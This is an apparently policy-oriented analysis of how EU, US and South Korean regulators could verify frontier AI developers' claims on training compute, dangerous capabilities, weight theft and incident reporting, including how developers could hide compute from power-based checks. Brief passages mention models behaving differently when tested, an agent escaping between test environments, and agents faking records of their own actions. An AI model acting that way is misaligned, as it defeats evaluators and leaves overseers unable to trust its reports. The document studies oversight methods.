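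Inspectors who physically count chips can also be deceived. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) describes a US indictment of three men linked to the server maker Super Micro, who allegedly smuggled chips to China. According to the indictment, the scheme used non-working replica servers with copied serial-number stickers to fool inspectors. The paper therefore recommends checking that the equipment works. In a compute investigation, a developer could use replicas to hide that it had moved its real chips to another building.

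### What electricity records can add

Electricity records are attractive as evidence because they come from outside the company. They would quickly expose a developer that claimed to run 5,000 chips in a building that used enough power for 50,000. They are much less useful against a developer that declares the right number of chips but hides some of the work those chips do.

The reason is that an operation has no fixed energy cost. The cost depends on the number format, the data and the chip's voltage, all of which the developer controls. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, calculated how much work a developer could hide from an inspector who has a perfectly accurate power meter. They assumed that the developer really did the work it declared. The inspector becomes suspicious only if the total energy is more than an honest run could have used,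 which leads to this limit:

Hidden operations ≤ [(e_high − e_low) × D + S] ÷ e_hidden

Here D is the number of declared operations, and e_high and e_low are the highest and lowest plausible amounts of energy each one uses. S is the uncertainty about the energy used by cooling and other overheads, and e_hidden is the least energy a hidden operation can use. If a declared operation could use between 1 and 1.5 units of energy and a hidden one uses 0.5, the developer can hide one operation for each one it declares, even if S is zero. The amount of hidden work is also limited by how much free time the machines have.

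Using measurements on A100 chips, Kimpson and colleagues found that the power record could fail to rule out hidden work equal to 116% of the machine's declared capacity. The figure can exceed 100% because hidden work may use a faster number format. This is a worst-case bound that a real machine might not reach, but a schedule designed to match the energy use of honest work still hid at least 41%. The bound fell to 5.9% when the inspector also had the strongest extra checks, such as rerunning the declared work under observed conditions.

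If the same percentages applied to the 50,000 chips, 41% of their capacity would be about 1.1 × 10^26 operations, enough for a second training run above the American threshold. Even 5.9% would be about 1.5 × 10^25, above the European threshold. So electricity records can support an investigation, but they can't show that a developer stayed below a threshold.

A fast electricity meter might show what kind of work the chips were doing. Chips in a large training run compute together and then pause to exchange results, so their power use rises and falls about once per second. A monthly electricity bill would not show this rhythm. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (2026) tests a way to detect it, but only on synthetic data, so the method still needs a trial on real training runs. A developer could also smooth out the rhythm with batteries, which data centres may install anyway to protect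 the grid. A second meter on the batteries would reveal it again.

### Accounting for every chip

A developer could prove that it has no secret training run by accounting for all its chips. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) describes a possible scheme in which the chips would produce receipts for each job. The developer would then show that the jobs used the full capacity of its data centres and that none contributed to a run above the threshold. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) suggests that signed measurements from chips could support the reporting thresholds in Biden's 2023 order and the EU AI Act.

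The accounts would have to be almost complete. At 40% utilisation, a run of 10^26 operations takes about 69 million chip-hours. A developer with 200,000 such chips has 1.75 billion chip-hours a year, so a hidden run of that size would need only 4% of them. To rule out a run at the EU threshold, the developer would have to account for more than 99.6% of its chip-hours. Ordinary records of repairs, crashes and idle time are unlikely to be that precise.

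Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, warn that better distributed training could also let many smaller data centres carry out one large run. They propose rerunning a sample of declared jobs in a data centre that both sides trust, but no such data centre exists yet. They think most of the methods they review need years of research, although physical inspections can often replace them.

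If the European Commission obtained the weights, it could make another estimate of the computation used in training. For many language models, training takes roughly six operations for each parameter and each token, which is a word or part of a word in the training data. A model with one trillion parameters trained on 17 trillion tokens would need about 1.02 × 10^26 operations. The Commission could count the parameters itself, but it would still depend on the developer's records for the number of tokens. The formula also needs adjusting for models that use only some of their parameters at a time.

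Even an accurate total for training compute doesn't show how dangerous a model is. According to Quinn Emanuel's *EU AI Act obligations on general purpose AI model providers*, the Commission considers compute the most suitable measure for now but an imperfect proxy for what a model can do. A developer that crosses the EU threshold may argue in its notice to the Commission that its model poses no systemic risk. To assess that argument, the Commission needs evidence about the model itself.

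### The model lacks a dangerous capability

In the opening case, testers would refute the developer's claim if they could reproducibly get even one useful answer about a biological weapon from the model. Repeated failures to get one would support the claim but not prove it. Test logs show how hard the developer tried to get such an answer, and a test by officials shows whether they can do better.

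*Frontier AI Auditing* sets out four levels of assurance, which help show how much access an auditor needs to reach a given conclusion. At the lowest level, auditors typically have a few weeks to query several versions of the model through an API. In January 2026, the paper described this level as the peak of current practice. Such an audit can find dangerous abilities that appear under standard tests, but it can miss abilities that take more sophisticated methods to find and anything the company deliberately conceals.

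At the next level, auditors work for months. They can remove the model's safeguards, read samples of the training and test logs, and interview staff from several departments. They also repeat some of the company's tests. For the weapons test, auditors could discover that the company had run it four times and reported only the best result. According to *Frontier AI Auditing*, audits at this level can catch such selective reporting but may still miss sophisticated fraud or problems in parts of the company the auditors didn't sample.

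An audit can also examine the wrong model. A developer may have a public version, earlier versions, internal research models and versions adapted for particular customers. *Frontier AI Auditing* warns that a good result for the public version may be accurate but misleading if staff use a more dangerous one internally. Officials should therefore ask the developer for a list of versions before choosing which to test, although this means relying on the developer for the list as well.

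Article 92 is the only power in force that clearly lets officials run such a test themselves. The main practical difficulty is protecting the weights from the testers and the questions from the developer. Scher and Thiergart suggest using secure areas inside chips, which run only code that both sides have approved and keep each side's secrets from the other. *Frontier AI Auditing* reports that OpenMined, which develops privacy software, has tried a similar approach with Anthropic and the UK's AI Security Institute, but only on small systems not in commercial use. Existing chips may also be too weak to withstand a determined attack by a government.

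If this technology matures, the Commission could keep its biological questions secret while the weights stay in the developer's data centre. Testers would still face the usual problems of model testing, such as a model that behaves differently when it detects a test.

### The weights are safe from theft

A developer's security policy shows what its staff are supposed to do. To find out whether the weights are safe, officials need the list of accounts that can open them, records of who has opened them, and logs of data leaving the network. Reports by hired security testers are particularly useful because the testers' job was to find weaknesses. Officials can check whether the company fixed each one and how long it took.

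Network logs are useful partly because weight files are large. A model with one trillion parameters takes up about two terabytes if each parameter uses two bytes. Copying it at ten megabytes per second would take more than two days. A log of outgoing traffic might show such a transfer, and a strict limit on transfer speed would make theft even slower. Officials could verify the limit by trying to send a harmless file of the same size. They would also have to check physical security, because an employee could bypass the limit by carrying a storage device out of the building.

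*Frontier AI Auditing* points out that a company can protect its public service well but leave its training machines or internal file stores exposed. It reports that at least two leading AI companies have had research secrets stolen. Testing the public service would not have revealed a weakness in those internal systems.

Article 91 lets the Commission request access logs and testers' reports from the developer. The AI laws of California, New York and Illinois give state officials only a description of the developer's security practices, although the states' attorneys general may be able to subpoena the records. Inspectors acting under section 705 could visit the premises and see whether staff follow the rules.

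A simulated attack would be the most direct check. If officials got hold of the weights, that would refute the claim, but a failed attempt would show only that those testers couldn't get them with the time and methods available. A foreign intelligence service could have more money, more patience or an insider's help. A thief who copies the weights also leaves the original file in place, so a company whose logs didn't record the copying may honestly believe that no one else has them.

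### Every serious incident has been reported

One unreported serious incident would refute the fourth claim. To confirm it, officials would need to know about every incident, including any that occurred during internal tests. The company's incident list is a poor starting point because it contains only what staff noticed and considered serious. Better evidence would include security alerts, network logs from test environments, and records of what AI agents did. Officials should also look at cases that staff closed as minor, since a company can shorten its list by defining "serious" narrowly.

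Outside reports can give officials a rough idea of how many incidents are missing. Suppose a company has reported 12 incidents. Victims, journalists and employees have independently told officials about eight, and six of those, or three-quarters, are on the company's list. If the list also contains three-quarters of all incidents, the true total is about 16. Officials know of 14 from the two sources combined, so about two are missing from both.

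This estimate assumes that the two sources are independent, which they rarely are. A dramatic attack is likely to appear in both, while outsiders may never hear about an agent that escaped from one test environment into another on the same company's network. The method would therefore underestimate the number of incidents that stayed inside the company, and officials would have to sample internal logs to find them.

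*Frontier AI Auditing* recommends random sampling of logs, protected channels for employees and rewards for whistleblowers. It also recommends that auditors draw a negative conclusion when a company refuses access without a good reason, which they can do by withholding a favourable opinion. A regulator, however, generally has to prove a breach before it can impose a fine, though it can fine the refusal itself if the law allows.

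Interviews would help too, because an engineer may remember an incident that was never logged. KIRO 7's *EU to crack down on AI deepfakes, illicit imagery and hacking*, an Associated Press report, states that the Commission reserves the right to interview AI companies' staff during investigations, but that right covers AI systems, not models. For an incident involving only a model, the Commission would have to rely on written answers or employees willing to talk.

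Some doubt would remain even with full access. Employees may not have noticed an incident, and agents may have faked the records of their own actions, as METR found after the Hugging Face attack.

### The claims and laws compared

In the table, "received only" means officials get the developer's own account. "Underlying records on demand" means they can order the developer to hand over records it made for its own work. "Direct test" means they can test the claim themselves, and "out of reach" means the law gives them no way to check it. An asterisk marks a cell that depends on an unsettled legal question.

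| Law | Training below threshold | No dangerous capability | Weights safe from theft | All serious incidents reported |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Articles 91 and 92 | Underlying records on demand | Direct test | Underlying records on demand* | Underlying records on demand* |
| AI laws of California, New York and Illinois | Out of reach | Received only | Received only | Received only |
| Defense Production Act, section 705 | Underlying records on demand | Underlying records on demand* | Underlying records on demand* | Underlying records on demand* |
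| Powers of the FTC and state attorneys general | Underlying records on demand | Underlying records on demand* | Underlying records on demand | Underlying records on demand |
| South Korea's AI Basic Act | Underlying records on demand | Underlying records on demand | Underlying records on demand* | Underlying records on demand |

Japan and the UK are missing because neither has a law that compels frontier developers to provide this evidence.

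The EU cell for the security of weights could change to "direct test" if Article 92 allows a simulated attack. The Commission could argue that the AI Act requires developers to protect their models and physical infrastructure, and that its own rules allow access to the machines that host a model. A developer could reply that Article 92 covers evaluating a model, not breaking into an office network. The Commission probably has a good case for examining the hosting machines, but a much weaker one for simulating an attack on the rest of the company's systems.

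The EU cell on incidents depends on whether the Act excludes testing before release, which is disputed. Boursorama's *L'Europe peut-elle vraiment protéger ses citoyens des dérives de l'IA?* (2026) reports that four members of the European Parliament, including Brando Benifei, one of the Act's main architects, think the Act does not cover testing. If they are right, the cell would be "out of reach" for incidents during tests of unreleased models.

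The state AI laws are least useful for checking claims about compute because their duties begin only once a developer starts training a model above the threshold. A developer that claims to be below it files nothing, and the laws give officials no right to examine its calculation. Nor does it have to hire an auditor in Illinois, where that duty applies only to large frontier developers. For the other three claims, an Illinois auditor may read the underlying records, but the AI law gives state officials no such right.

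Section 705 allows capability testing only if running a model counts as inspecting "property". Whether it can be used to check claims about weights and incidents depends on how closely the demand relates to national defence. The FTC might try to order a developer to run a test and report the result, but no court has decided whether it can. South Korea's cell on weights is based on the assumption that theft is among the risks that developers must reduce.

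### The case for building the capacity to verify

The EU has the strongest entry in the table, but it has not publicly used its power to test. In a November 2026 open letter, The Future Society, CeSIA and Pour Demain asked the EU to build the capacity to verify what developers declare about themselves. Developers calculate their own training compute, for example, and choose and run many of their own safety tests. According to Uuk, the three groups argue that the risk has changed greatly this year because the newest models have dangerous hacking abilities and AI systems have attacked European computers.

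Commission officials are more confident in the current system. Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier told AFP that the European rules were well suited to the situation, and Arab48 reports that Virkkunen considers the EU's tools sufficient. Those tools also include testing and withdrawal, so neither official is claiming that documents and fines alone are enough.

One could still argue for relying on documents rather than testing. The Commission can demand almost any relevant record, and it can fine a developer 3% of its turnover for a false answer. To lie, a company may need engineers, managers and lawyers to stay silent for years. Reading documents is also cheaper than testing and puts fewer copies of the weights at risk. The Commission told AFP that several developers, which it did not name, had already complied with its requests.

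This argument is fairly strong for training compute. A false total would contradict invoices, purchase records and job logs that many people have seen, so a developer would have good reason to fear discovery. The Commission would need a few engineers who can read the logs, but not a large laboratory.

The power to demand documents, backed by fines, is much weaker for checking claims about dangerous capabilities. Fines discourage lies and carelessness, but they can't make a developer aware of an ability that its best tests failed to find. The developer could hand over every document and still be wrong. The same applies to thefts and incidents that nobody at the company noticed. To check these claims, officials need their own technical capacity, as the letter argues.

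That capacity would be cheap compared with the possible fines. *Frontier AI Auditing* very roughly estimates that an audit at its second level would cost $1 million or more. At that rate, one audit for each of the ten or so companies with the most advanced models would cost at least $10 million in total, about a sixtieth of the maximum fine for a single company with a turnover of $20 billion.

The Associated Press reported in the summer that the Commission's AI Office was adding 38 people to monitor AI companies. The Commission has also recruited outside researchers, including specialists from METR, according to 24 Chasa's *Страхове от AI разтърсиха Силициевата долина, Европа обаче остава спокойна*, which summarises a Politico article. METR's work with OpenAI gives its specialists relevant experience, but also means the Commission has to check them for conflicts of interest before they examine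 OpenAI's models.

More staff would not remove every obstacle. A European official told AFP that delays like the one before ENISA's test of Mythos could happen again.
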